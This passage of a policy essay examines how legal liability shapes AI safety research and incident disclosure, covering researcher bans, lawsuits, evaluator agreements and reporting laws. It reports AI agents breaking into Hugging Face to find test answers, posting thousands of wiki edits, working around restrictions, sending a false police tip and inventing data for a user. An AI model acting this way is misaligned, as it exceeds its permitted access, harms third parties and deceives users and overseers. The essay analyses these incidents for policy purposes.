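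Developers have a good reason for these terms. A researcher who asks a chatbot for instructions to make a nerve agent types the same words as a terrorist, and the developer may not be able to tell them apart. But a ban can also end the researcher's other work on the model, and the developer can impose one without having to convince a judge.

Other publications repeat this complaint without adding much evidence. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) quotes earlier work that says companies discourage safety research by implicitly threatening bans. The same sentence appears in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024), a policy memo based on the safe-harbour paper.

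A company can also sue for breach of its terms of service. In 2023 X Corp., which owns the social network formerly called Twitter, sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit that had published critical reports about hate speech on the platform. X said the Center had broken its terms by collecting posts automatically and had used another organisation's login to reach data held by an analytics company. It said the reports had driven advertisers away and demanded tens of millions of dollars.

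X did not sue for defamation, so it did not have to prove that the reports were false. Charles Breyer, a federal judge in San Francisco, dismissed the case in March 2024, and X appealed. Breyer concluded that X wanted to punish the Center for its speech, and that it could not collect damages for harm to its reputation without meeting the requirements of a defamation claim.

The reasoning resembles that in *Food Lion*. It would help an AI evaluator whose findings drove away a developer's customers, but the developer could still close the evaluator's account or sue over costs that the testing itself caused. *Cohen v. Cowles Media* shows that a speaker can be liable for breaking a promise even if what they said was true.

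### Computer-access and copyright law

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, allows a company to sue someone who enters its computers without permission. X also relied on this law, but Breyer found that the company had not alleged the kind of technological loss the act requires. OpenAI also accused the New York Times of hacking ChatGPT to produce evidence for the newspaper's copyright suit against it, and asked the court to dismiss claims partly on that ground.

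Under this law, permission can matter more than accuracy. Suppose a security start-up's AI agents enter a developer's business systems through another company's software and reach customers' contact details. The start-up publishes an account of the intrusion. The developer complains that the account exaggerates the risk and that the start-up broke the rules of the developer's bug bounty, a programme that pays people who report flaws.

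If the developer sued over the alleged exaggeration, it would have to prove that a statement was false and, if it was a public figure, that it was made with actual malice. If it sued over the intrusion, the main issue would be whether the start-up had permission, and an accurate account of how the agents got in would help the developer's case. The customers whose details the agents reached could also reasonably object to being part of someone else's experiment.

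Copyright law can create similar difficulties. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works, including software. In the early 2000s, Princeton researchers withdrew an accepted conference paper after the music industry threatened them under the act. Software companies responded to such stories by saying that researchers had given the government very little evidence that the law was stopping honest security testing. Gamero-Garrido and colleagues designed their study partly to answer that objection.

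### Subpoenas

A critic can face legal costs without being accused of anything. In October 2025, NBC News reported that OpenAI had sent subpoenas (legal demands for documents or testimony) that year to at least seven non-profits that had criticised it. OpenAI sent them while defending a lawsuit by Elon Musk. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at Encode, one of the non-profits, said a sheriff's deputy had come to his home to deliver a subpoena for private messages about a California AI safety bill.

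Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode had supported Musk's side in court and that OpenAI had legitimate questions about who was funding its critics. Encode said that Musk was not funding it. A defendant may look for evidence that its opponent is organising a campaign against it, but messages about state legislation seem only loosely related to that purpose.

Someone who receives a subpoena can ask a judge to narrow or cancel it, but will usually need a lawyer to do so. In Doe and Whittaker's survey on security research, 17% of the people who reported legal threats to themselves or their employer had received a subpoena or another demand for information.

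Of the legal tools that companies have used against outside researchers, only defamation depends on a false statement:

| Tool | What the company objects to or wants | Does it help the researcher that the finding was accurate? |
|---|---|---|
| Account ban | The researcher broke the terms of use | No, and the company need not go to court |
| Suit for breach of contract | The researcher broke the terms of use or a confidentiality agreement | No, though a court may refuse damages for lost reputation |
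| Computer-access law | The researcher entered a system without permission | No, and the report may help prove the entry |
| Copyright circumvention law | The researcher got around a technical lock | No |
| Subpoena | It wants the researcher's documents or testimony | No |
| Defamation | The researcher published a damaging falsehood | Yes |

The *Sullivan* rule would therefore help with the last row and do little about the others. Part of its rationale still applies to them, because a ban can deter a true and useful finding as effectively as a libel suit. But the argument that honest error is inevitable is weaker when a researcher knowingly breaks a clear rule than when the terms are so vague that nobody can tell what testing they allow.

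### Promises not to sue

To find out how companies respond when researchers ask for permission, Gamero-Garrido and colleagues had two academics and two independent researchers write to 75 makers of consumer technology. They excluded companies that might not have received the request and exchanges they had ended themselves, which left 53 companies. The academics got permission from 13 of 33 companies, and the independent researchers from 2 of 20.

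Only two of the 15 permissions came without conditions. Most of the companies wanted advance warning of any findings, which is reasonable if they have a flaw to fix, but four wanted editorial control over the published report. A researcher who accepted that condition would be safer from a lawsuit but less free to criticise the product.

Longpre and colleagues proposed a safe harbour with two standard promises that would apply without researchers having to request them individually. A developer would promise not to take legal action against anyone who tested its models in good faith and followed its disclosure rules, which usually require researchers to keep a flaw confidential for up to 90 days. It would also promise to make reasonable efforts not to penalise their accounts, and to give them an appeal if it did. The second promise is necessary because a company that has agreed not to sue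 researchers can still ban them.

Under the proposal, the developer could not decide alone whether someone had acted in good faith, a power that Meta and Anthropic had reserved in their existing policies for security research. The first promise covers "any legal action", so it would apparently stop the developer from suing the university group that miscounted the pharmacy chatbot's dangerous answers, whether for defamation or over the terms of use. Others could still sue the group, and prosecutors could still charge researchers.

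More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter supporting a safe harbour, but companies adopted only parts of it. *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (Klyman, Longpre and colleagues, 2025) credits an early draft of the proposal with persuading OpenAI to extend its legal protection to some research on model flaws and, in limited cases, academic safety research. Anthropic later began paying for new ways to bypass its models' safeguards in dangerous fields such as biological weapons. Cohere allowed stress testing but made no explicit legal promise.

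In February 2025 they still knew of no major developer with comprehensive protections. They were judging the response to their own proposal, but the policies they describe are public, so readers can check them. Their 2024 memo reports that several companies had said they would not change their practices until the government made them, which may explain the slow progress.

### What the government has protected

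In 2022 the US Justice Department told prosecutors not to bring charges under the federal anti-hacking law over good-faith security research. The policy covers people who access a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw and who take care to avoid harm. Such a policy would have helped Bret McDanel, who served a prison sentence before the government reversed its position on his case.

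The policy gives AI evaluators less protection. It does not bind companies that want to sue, and the department can withdraw it. It also defines research in terms of security flaws, which clearly covers someone who finds a way into other users' chat histories but may not cover someone who counts how often a chatbot recommends a dangerous dose.

Researchers also asked for an exemption from section 1201 of the copyright law for work on the bias, trustworthiness and safety of AI. According to Klyman and colleagues, the Justice Department's computer crime section and Senator Mark Warner supported the request. The Librarian of Congress refused it in October 2024 on the Copyright Office's advice. The Office reasoned that an exemption would not solve the researchers' difficulties, because these came from companies' control of their own online platforms. This is consistent with the researchers' complaints,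 which were mostly about terms of service and suspended accounts. An existing exemption for security research remained in force.

### METR's right to publish

An evaluator with enough bargaining power can negotiate its own protection. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had begun giving a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, access similar to that of Anthropic's employees. METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic said it could not publish all its safety information because some would help malicious people or competitors, so it wanted outsiders to examine the evidence and report their conclusions.

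Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions about risk, but it can remove non-public information from the reports. METR can then tell readers that Anthropic removed information and whether the findings depend on it. In the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR freely published its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to protect information that could speed up other developers.

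The arrangement left room for disagreement. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models in July had been low, but added that those models had plausibly crossed the company's own early warning threshold. Readers might not have learned of this disagreement if Anthropic had controlled the conclusions as well as the evidence.

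A developer can still refuse future access to an evaluator who has the right to publish. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) warns that evaluators who need a developer's cooperation may avoid findings that could jeopardize that access. In other industries, compulsory audits and standard terms reduce this pressure. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) suggests protecting evaluators from liability when they test and report within agreed limits, so that they have less reason to soften their conclusions, but it notes that negotiating such terms could make agreements more expensive. Neither the METR contract nor this kind of protection would help a researcher who has no agreement with the developer.

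### Dismissal at OpenAI

Outside evaluators also depend on employees willing to explain what the evaluators are looking at. In autumn 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who had accused it of putting its corporate interests before safety. *OpenAI Fires 3 Safety Researchers in Dispute Over AI Risks* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the company called their conduct a "breach of trust" and said they had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information.

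They deny sharing anything outside the scope of their jobs. Their account appears in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), an opinion piece co-written by Alex Turner and Amber Scorah that strongly criticises OpenAI. Korbak had been a contact for one of the outside evaluators investigating an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Wang said she had opened an executive's email by accident and reported it within minutes. Balesni said he was told that OpenAI no longer trusted him because he talked too much to outside safety organisations.

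An AI company needs some control over what its staff share, since a careless message could reveal a security weakness or a customer's data. Without seeing the relevant messages and policies, outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI punished a real breach or unwelcome candour, and its other employees may not be able to tell either. Those employees may become more careful, like the people in Penney's survey who imagined a friend receiving a legal notice, and an engineer worried about being fired might answer an evaluator's questions as briefly as possible. Nobody has yet measured whether this happened at OpenAI.

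The *Sullivan* rule does not apply to a dismissal like this, because a private company can fire someone without going to court. Whistleblower statutes may protect some employees, depending on what they disclosed and to whom.

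## The AI incident disclosures of 2026 and the lawsuits that followed

Between July and October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic admitted that their AI agents, which carry out long tasks without step-by-step instructions, had interfered with other organisations' computers and websites. Plaintiffs have since used some of these admissions in lawsuits against the companies. If liability chills disclosure, we would expect the companies to have published less, published later or left out more after the lawsuits began.

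### What the companies disclosed

On 16 July Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, announced that an AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the agent was its own. Several of its models had been taking an internal test of their hacking abilities, and they broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers.

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on 26 August, a security alert on 19 July led its staff to the agents' activity, and they connected it to Hugging Face the next day. OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly two days after the alert, but one of its teams had seen agents reach the internet without permission in late May, about eight weeks before that disclosure. OpenAI says the people who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not know the full extent of the earlier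 behaviour. A reporting deadline that starts only when managers understand a problem gives a company little reason to pass warnings upwards quickly.

OpenAI's first account was also vague. Fortune (2026) reported on 24 July that AI executives were demanding more details and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had avoided journalists' questions. The company promised a technical report but gave no date. Over the following days, it said that the unnamed model in its announcement was a research prototype, and that agents had used exposed login details for four accounts on other services. Fortune (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had now named a piece of software that Hugging Face had not, and argued that outsiders needed more information from every organisation involved. The technical report came out on 26 August, alongside an independent investigation by the research groups METR and Redwood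 Research.

The next incident became public on 4 September, when researchers led by the Nightingale Collective described roughly 17,000 posts on DSEwiki, a German wiki for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged the next day that its agents had written to outside websites and that it had not told the public. Its leaders had known for weeks, according to a Reuters story summarised in The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. A spokesperson said that OpenAI's lawyers had not discouraged an investigation, which leaves open whether they had advised against publishing the results.

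OpenAI had treated the wiki posts as a research finding rather than a security breach, and said that the industry had no clear standard for reporting this kind of behaviour. The Next Web pointed out that OpenAI had signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. But companies make those reports to regulators, and thousands of posts on an abandoned wiki may not qualify as a serious breach.

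On 16 September OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. Misalignment here means that a model acts against the intentions of its developer or user. Fried and Sabin (2026) report in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that OpenAI will publish a case within six business days if it is ready for disclosure, and within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. Complex cases, which generally involve third parties, will take longer, and legal obligations can delay the details. The incidents most likely to have victims who could sue therefore have the loosest deadline.

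The framework still allowed OpenAI to disclose more, and sooner, than it had before. 澎湃新闻's *OpenAI调整安全问题披露机制* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that the company had often delayed disclosure until it could combine several cases or publish them alongside a new model. OpenAI can now report behaviour that has harmed nobody and that it does not fully understand. It released six cases with the framework, the oldest from October 2025. In one, a model that could not find a California county's revenue data invented figures and told the user they came from the requested source.

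By 26 September, OpenAI had also privately notified more than 100 organisations about misaligned activity by its agents, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). Zahn, in *OpenAI has notified over 100 organizations about its own AI agents*, reports that four were Australian government bodies. Each notice gave a possible plaintiff information it might not have had, though not every notice concerned a break-in. Ruberry (2026), in *Legal risks mount for OpenAI*, linked the notices to the company's growing legal exposure.

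On 9 October, Anthropic published its own disclosure, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which reported that its model Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

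In one of these cases, Claude sent a false tip in July to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Fortune and The Business Times reported in October that the tip was marked as spam, and that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". The police had a good argument, because a false tip can waste detectives' time or cast suspicion on an innocent person, and a private warning on the day Anthropic noticed would have helped the police more than a careful public report later. However, the two months include the time before Anthropic noticed, when fear of liability could not have influenced its decision to report.

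### Who sued

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a non-profit law group, filed the first suit over the Hugging Face break-in on 29 September (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). Hugging Face itself was cooperating with OpenAI, and its chief executive had publicly thanked OpenAI. LASST wants a court order to stop OpenAI's agents from hacking again (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*).

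According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), LASST accuses OpenAI of knowingly entering Hugging Face's computers without permission, which California's computer crime law forbids. LASST also relies on a state law, in force since January 2026, that prevents a defendant from arguing that its AI caused the harm autonomously. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit". LASST must still show that the company acted knowingly, and Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* reports its allegation that OpenAI knew its agents were out of control. What OpenAI published in August about its team's observations in May is therefore relevant to whether it acted knowingly.

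State attorneys general had begun suing OpenAI over ChatGPT before the break-in. Florida filed on 1 June, seven weeks before OpenAI's first disclosure. The Florida Attorney General's Office's *Complaint* (2026) opens by answering a passage from OpenAI's page on parental controls with "Not so." Eight more states sued on 14 October. According to Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), they allege that ChatGPT wins users' trust and then reinforces their delusions, gives them dangerous medical advice and helps them plan violence. Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, accused OpenAI of calling ChatGPT safe while it did these things. OpenAI replied that no system can be perfect and that it had built protections for young users that many competitors lacked.

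These suits mainly concern a consumer product and how OpenAI advertised it, so they are not a punishment for reporting the summer's incidents. But the incidents did enter the argument, and Fortune's headline, *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026), comes from one of the states' accusations.

Texas followed on 23 October, suing OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, for deceptive trade practices. Smalley (2026), in *Texas sues OpenAI for deceiving consumers about safety*, reports that the state wants up to $10,000 for each violation. If a court counted one violation for each of a million users, the maximum penalty would be $10 billion. The threat of a large award can frighten a company, as it frightened newspapers in the 1960s, but Texas is seeking penalties for claims that a product was safe, not for an admission that it had failed.

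In November, plaintiffs began to challenge the development of AI itself. On 12 November four non-profits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under California's Unfair Competition Law, one of the laws that Marc Kasky had used against Nike. They want an injunction rather than damages. The law now requires private plaintiffs to have lost money or property, so the non-profits will have to show that the companies' conduct caused them such a loss.

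California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, does not face that requirement. He sued OpenAI on 16 November (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). The state accuses OpenAI of misleading the public and of creating a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with the community's safety or comfort. The California Attorney General's Office argued in its announcement, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's experiments. This claim concerns harm to third parties, and organisations that had no dealings with OpenAI have a strong reason to want someone to make it.

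### How plaintiffs use a company's words

None of these plaintiffs is suing for defamation. They use the companies' statements to prove that an incident happened, that a company knew about a danger, or that its earlier reassurances were misleading. Each use gives a company a different reason to be careful about what it publishes.

In the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the state says OpenAI recently admitted to the office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. This is the complaint's most striking proof that incidents happened. Other developers will notice that OpenAI gave the figure to an investigator who then used it in a lawsuit. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the Federal Aviation Administration because they feared the same outcome. The state hardly needs OpenAI's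 word to prove the Hugging Face break-in, though, because Hugging Face had already announced it.

The state also says OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack, but OpenAI's published account is that its own alert led to the discovery and that it then notified Hugging Face. If OpenAI is right, its detailed public timeline will help its defence, an advantage of disclosure that a company's lawyers may overlook.

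Companies have the strongest reason to withhold statements that prove what they knew. California alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. Outsiders could hardly have known what OpenAI's team saw in May if the company had not published it. A cautious lawyer would want to cut such details from the next report, though they are among the most useful to other developers because they show how a warning can fail to reach the people who need it.

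The non-profits rely on much more general warnings. In Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, they quote Altman's 2015 prediction that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world", which Texas also used. They also cite Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that things will go very badly, and a Google DeepMind paper on the severe harms that human-level AI could cause. A prediction as old and general as Altman's is weak evidence that OpenAI knew a particular test was unsafe, but it better supports the non-profits' argument that the companies should not be building systems they believe they may be unable to control.

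The non-profits also quote the document Anthropic filed with regulators to sell shares to the public. On 10 November Anthropic amended it to say that an AI catastrophe might be too large for the whole insurance industry to cover, and two days later that statement was quoted in a lawsuit. But Anthropic could not safely have left out a risk it considered important, because investors can sue a company that hides one, so here the fear of liability encouraged a frank statement. Google DeepMind has no similar obligation to publish research on extreme risks, so lawsuits that quote such papers are more likely to discourage it from publishing them.

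The non-profits begin with four examples to show that AI agents are already causing harm: an attempt to hack a university's digital library, unauthorised access to an Australian government health database, the false tip in Philadelphia, and access to paywalled vote count data from Georgia. All four involve OpenAI or Anthropic, but Google, Meta and SpaceX are also defendants, so companies could be sued without being involved in any of the examples.

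California uses OpenAI's reassurances differently, alleging that they were themselves misleading. The state alleges that OpenAI promised strict control and constant oversight of its experiments while failing to follow its own policies. A company can reduce the risk of such a claim by promising less, without withholding any incident reports.

The Sullivan rule would be most relevant to these reassurances, because the state says they were misleading. If the state had to prove actual malice, OpenAI could cite Brennan's ruling on the stories in the Times's files to argue that what one team knew in May does not show what the people who wrote its public statements knew. But a court is more likely to treat assurances to customers as commercial speech, as the California Supreme Court did in Nike's case.

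OpenAI told Fried and Sabin that the incidents happened partly because it lacked sufficient security controls and partly because its models improved faster than it expected. A plaintiff could use this one remark to confirm the incidents, argue that OpenAI should have done more, and contradict its earlier claims about its safeguards. But many security experts thought that basic controls could have prevented many of the incidents. If they are right, lawsuits that make companies pay for missing controls could prevent harm, even if they also make companies more guarded about what they disclose.

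### Before and after 29 September

The most natural way to test whether the companies became less open is to compare their disclosures before and after the LASST suit, because it was the first lawsuit over the Hugging Face break-in.

| Disclosure | Timing relative to the suit | Delay | What preceded it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Hugging Face break-in, 21 July | 70 days before | Two days from the alert; about eight weeks from the signs in May | Hugging Face had announced the break-in |
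| OpenAI: wiki posts, 5 September | 24 days before | Weeks after leaders knew, according to Reuters | Outside researchers had published them |
| OpenAI: six further cases, 16 September | 13 days before | Up to about 11 months from the event | OpenAI had promised a reporting framework |
| OpenAI: number of organisations notified, about 1 October | Two days after | A few days from the date the count covers | The press had reported several incidents |
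| Anthropic: unintended actions, 9 October | Ten days after | About two months for the false tip, by the police's account | Anthropic had investigated its own tests |

There is no sign here that disclosures declined immediately after the suit. OpenAI announced its 100 notices within days, and Anthropic published a report that embarrassed it in front of several government agencies. Anthropic knew about the legal danger, having warned that liability for autonomous AI was an open question, as Kovacs (2026) reported on 30 September in *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit*. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that METR could publish conclusions about Anthropic's risks without the company's approval. But OpenAI had sent the notices before LASST sued, and Anthropic had probably begun its investigation by then too. A lawsuit could have more effect on reports that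 a company has not yet started to write.

Disclosure delays also did not clearly grow after the suit. The longest delays in the table are OpenAI's, from before the suit, and much of the delay over the Philadelphia tip probably came before it too. OpenAI's new timetable will make a better test, because outsiders will be able to measure whether the company starts missing its deadlines of six and 12 business days or moves more cases to the slower track.

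The evidence on vagueness is more mixed. OpenAI was vague in July, when nobody had sued over the break-in, and became more specific during August. In November, however, California complained that OpenAI had answered its subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages. That description comes from OpenAI's opponent, and any company that expects a lawsuit has reason to answer an investigator narrowly. If the description is fair, OpenAI told the state's investigators little more about most incidents than it had published on its blog.

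*California sued OpenAI, alleging that inadequate safeguards allowed autonomous AI agents* (Hetzscholdt, 2026) presents ChatGPT's summary of the complaint. According to the summary, OpenAI had made 27 incidents public, about a third of the 80 it admitted to the state. An AI-written summary is a weak source, and some of the unpublished incidents may have been trivial. There is also no earlier figure for comparison. If OpenAI had published only a third of its incidents before September as well, the figure would show secrecy but not a chilling effect.

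OpenAI already had reason to fear lawsuits in July, because Florida had sued it and private plaintiffs were suing over ChatGPT. If those cases had already made the company cautious, one more suit might change little, and the before-and-after comparison would miss the effect. By early December, only about ten weeks had passed since the LASST suit, too little time to judge investigations that can take months.

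### Other reasons to disclose or stay silent

Discovery by outsiders explains many of the disclosures. OpenAI disclosed the break-in after Hugging Face had announced it, and the wiki posts after researchers had found them. According to press reports that the non-profits cite, journalists revealed on 23 September that OpenAI's agents had also tried to breach four other targets. As in the earlier example of the deleted files, a company gains little from silence once other people can trace an incident to it. OpenAI and Anthropic may therefore have continued to disclose incidents because they no longer expected to keep them secret, not because they were unafraid of lawsuits. The six cases of 16 September are better evidence of voluntary disclosure, though OpenAI published them just 11 days after admitting that it had kept quiet about the wiki.

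Government pressure could both encourage and discourage disclosure. A company under investigation may publish more to show that it is responsible, while telling investigators as little as possible. A company that expects regulation also has a reason to propose its own rules first. Kai Chen, a research lead at OpenAI, told Fried and Sabin that the new framework was voluntary and that the company hoped it would inform shared standards and regulations.

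The planned share sale may plausibly have influenced Anthropic's decision to disclose. Fortune reported in October that the company had filed to go public on the 26th of that month, 17 days after its report on Claude's unintended actions. A company is better off revealing bad news before it sells shares than having buyers discover it afterwards. This explains OpenAI's behaviour less well, because Altman said in September that the company would not go public in 2026 and that doing so would be unwise given the state of AI safety. However, OpenAI was reportedly discussing new funding with large investors, who would also want to know about its incidents.

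The number of reports may also depend on whether employees are willing to speak up. OpenAI's framework lets any employee flag a case and appeal to senior leaders if a colleague decides against publishing it. But the company dismissed three safety researchers that autumn in a dispute over sensitive information. If the number of reports fell in 2027, fear of managers could explain the drop as easily as fear of lawsuits.

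Developers continued to disclose incidents after the first hacking suit, but the record is not enough to determine how many more reports they would have published, or how much franker those reports would have been, if nobody could have sued.

### Evidence that companies withhold

A record of disclosures omits incidents that companies never mention. Sean McGregor, who founded the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harm from AI, has spent eight years trying to obtain them. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (2026), posted a month before the Hugging Face disclosure, McGregor writes that companies understand AI failures best but have not contributed their records to the project as hoped.

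McGregor blames liability, because plaintiffs could obtain a company's records of harm in discovery. McGregor cites a trial over social media addiction in which a jury found Meta and Google liable in March 2026, with about 2,000 similar suits pending. Many companies instead collect complaints and bug reports, which serve some of the same purposes without calling anything an incident or a harm.

This account comes from long experience and many conversations, but McGregor names no company that withheld a particular report for this reason. Companies also have commercial reasons not to give a public database a list of their failures. McGregor advises them to have their lawyers turn incidents into engineering requirements in a way that does not increase liability. That would help a company fix its own product, but other developers and the public might learn nothing.

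The evidence about Meta is more direct, though it concerns virtual reality and social media rather than AI. In September 2025 the Washington Post reported that current and former employees had told Congress that Meta's lawyers screened, edited and sometimes blocked research on children's safety in virtual reality. The employees said the company had tightened its rules after Frances Haugen, a former employee, leaked internal research in 2021. It advised researchers to involve lawyers, so that legal privilege would protect their communications, and to avoid words such as "illegal".

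Meta replied that its critics had stitched together a few examples to fit a false narrative, and that since the start of 2022 it had approved nearly 180 studies of social issues in that part of its business, including young people's safety. With that many approvals, Meta had not abandoned such research, but lawyers could still have changed what the researchers asked or wrote. It is unclear from the employees' examples how often lawyers intervened, and the company may have feared another damaging leak as much as a lawsuit.

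A month later, Yvonne Williams, a judge in Washington, DC, ruled in a separate case that Meta could not use legal privilege to withhold some documents about research on harm to teenagers. Williams found that lawyers had advised researchers to limit or remove findings to reduce the company's liability. Meta described the discussions as routine legal advice and said that nobody had deleted any findings. Of these examples, this is the clearest case of liability affecting what researchers wrote. It also shows that giving such advice is risky, since the advice itself became evidence.

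## Legal protections for AI incident reports

A company's lawyers have reason to cut a finding from an incident report if a newspaper, a plaintiff or a regulator could use it against the company. Lawmakers can reduce that risk in four main ways, from narrowest to widest: keep the report confidential, bar it from evidence, waive penalties for what it reveals, or make the company immune from damages. The AI statutes passed so far mostly require reports and keep them confidential, but still let injured people sue. The wider protections appear mainly in bills and in reports of informal federal advice.

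No federal law generally requires AI developers to disclose dangerous behaviour that has not yet caused concrete harm, as Merken and Scarcella (2026) explain in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* Public companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors, and every state requires companies to tell people when certain personal data leaks. A model that evades its developer's controls during a test might trigger neither rule.

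### Confidential reports

When an agency keeps reports confidential, a developer can tell the government about a failure without also telling journalists and potential plaintiffs. However, customers cannot use the reports to compare products, and injured people cannot learn from them that an AI system was involved.

California took this approach in *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026. The law covers developers of frontier models, meaning models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law, and from 2027 the Office will publish only anonymised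 totals once a year.

Few of the incidents that companies disclosed in 2026 would clearly qualify. The statute lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works), and a person dies or is injured as a result;
- a catastrophic risk materialises, which means a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage;
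- a developer loses control of a model and a person dies or is injured;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

The break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody, so OpenAI would have had to report it only if it met the last description. A developer whose AI office assistant destroyed $10 million of clients' files would not have to report the loss.

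The confidentiality also has limits. The Office and the state's attorney general may share reports with the legislature, the governor, other state agencies and the federal government. The statute does not bar the use of reports as evidence, and its closing provisions preserve all rights and remedies under existing law. An exemption from a public records law does not by itself stop a plaintiff from demanding the developer's own copy in discovery. The developer therefore avoids publicity, but a plaintiff could still use a frank report against it in court.

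New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is similar but stricter. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. IRMI, which publishes guidance on risk and insurance, says a developer must report a critical incident within 72 hours of either determining that it has occurred or learning enough to reasonably believe so. The 72 hours could therefore start when engineers have seen convincing evidence, even if senior managers have not yet concluded that an incident occurred.

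The New York office that receives the reports must consider sending them to the state's attorney general, who can seek up to $1 million for a first violation of the act and $3 million for later ones. Clients cannot sue a developer for reporting late, but they keep any claim they already had over the incident itself.

A report written in 72 hours will probably contain more honest mistakes than one written in 15 days. Both states let a developer file an amended report when it learns more, but if a plaintiff obtains both versions, neither state stops the plaintiff from showing a jury how they differ.

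A developer could abuse confidentiality by sending the state the "short and plain statement" that both laws ask for, then telling worried customers only that the matter is with the authorities. California partly guards against excessive secrecy in the safety documents developers must publish. A developer that redacts one must describe and justify the redaction, as far as it safely can, and keep the original for five years.

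The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. The duty has applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine these developers since August 2026. A serious incident is broadly one that leads to death, a breach of fundamental rights law, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, or serious harm to health, property or the environment. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* warns that the duty has important limitations, and urges regulators to interpret it in light of its purpose so that incidents like the Hugging Face break-in do not go unreported.

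European officials must generally keep what they receive confidential, but Article 78(5) lets them share it with foreign regulators under suitable confidentiality agreements. An American developer's lawyers may therefore worry that a report filed in Brussels will reach an agency in Washington.

### Employees who report

California also protects some of the people who learn about failures first. Under SB 53, a frontier developer may not punish an employee responsible for managing the risk of critical incidents for reporting a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the information shows such a danger or violation, so a reasonable mistake does not remove the protection.

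If the employee shows that the report contributed to their dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Sullivan had to meet a similarly demanding standard to win damages from a critic, but here the burden falls on the developer, the more powerful party. When deciding whether to issue a temporary order against the developer, a judge must also consider the "chilling effect" on other employees.

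SB 53's new protection requires the employee to report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem, not to a journalist or outside evaluator. It would not cover an engineer dismissed for talking too freely to a safety organisation, which is what Mikita Balesni says happened to him at OpenAI. It would also not cover an engineer who reported the file deletions to the attorney general, because losing $10 million of files is far from a catastrophe. An older state whistleblower law, which SB 53 leaves in place, might still help if the engineer reasonably believed that the company had broken the law.

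### Barring reports from evidence

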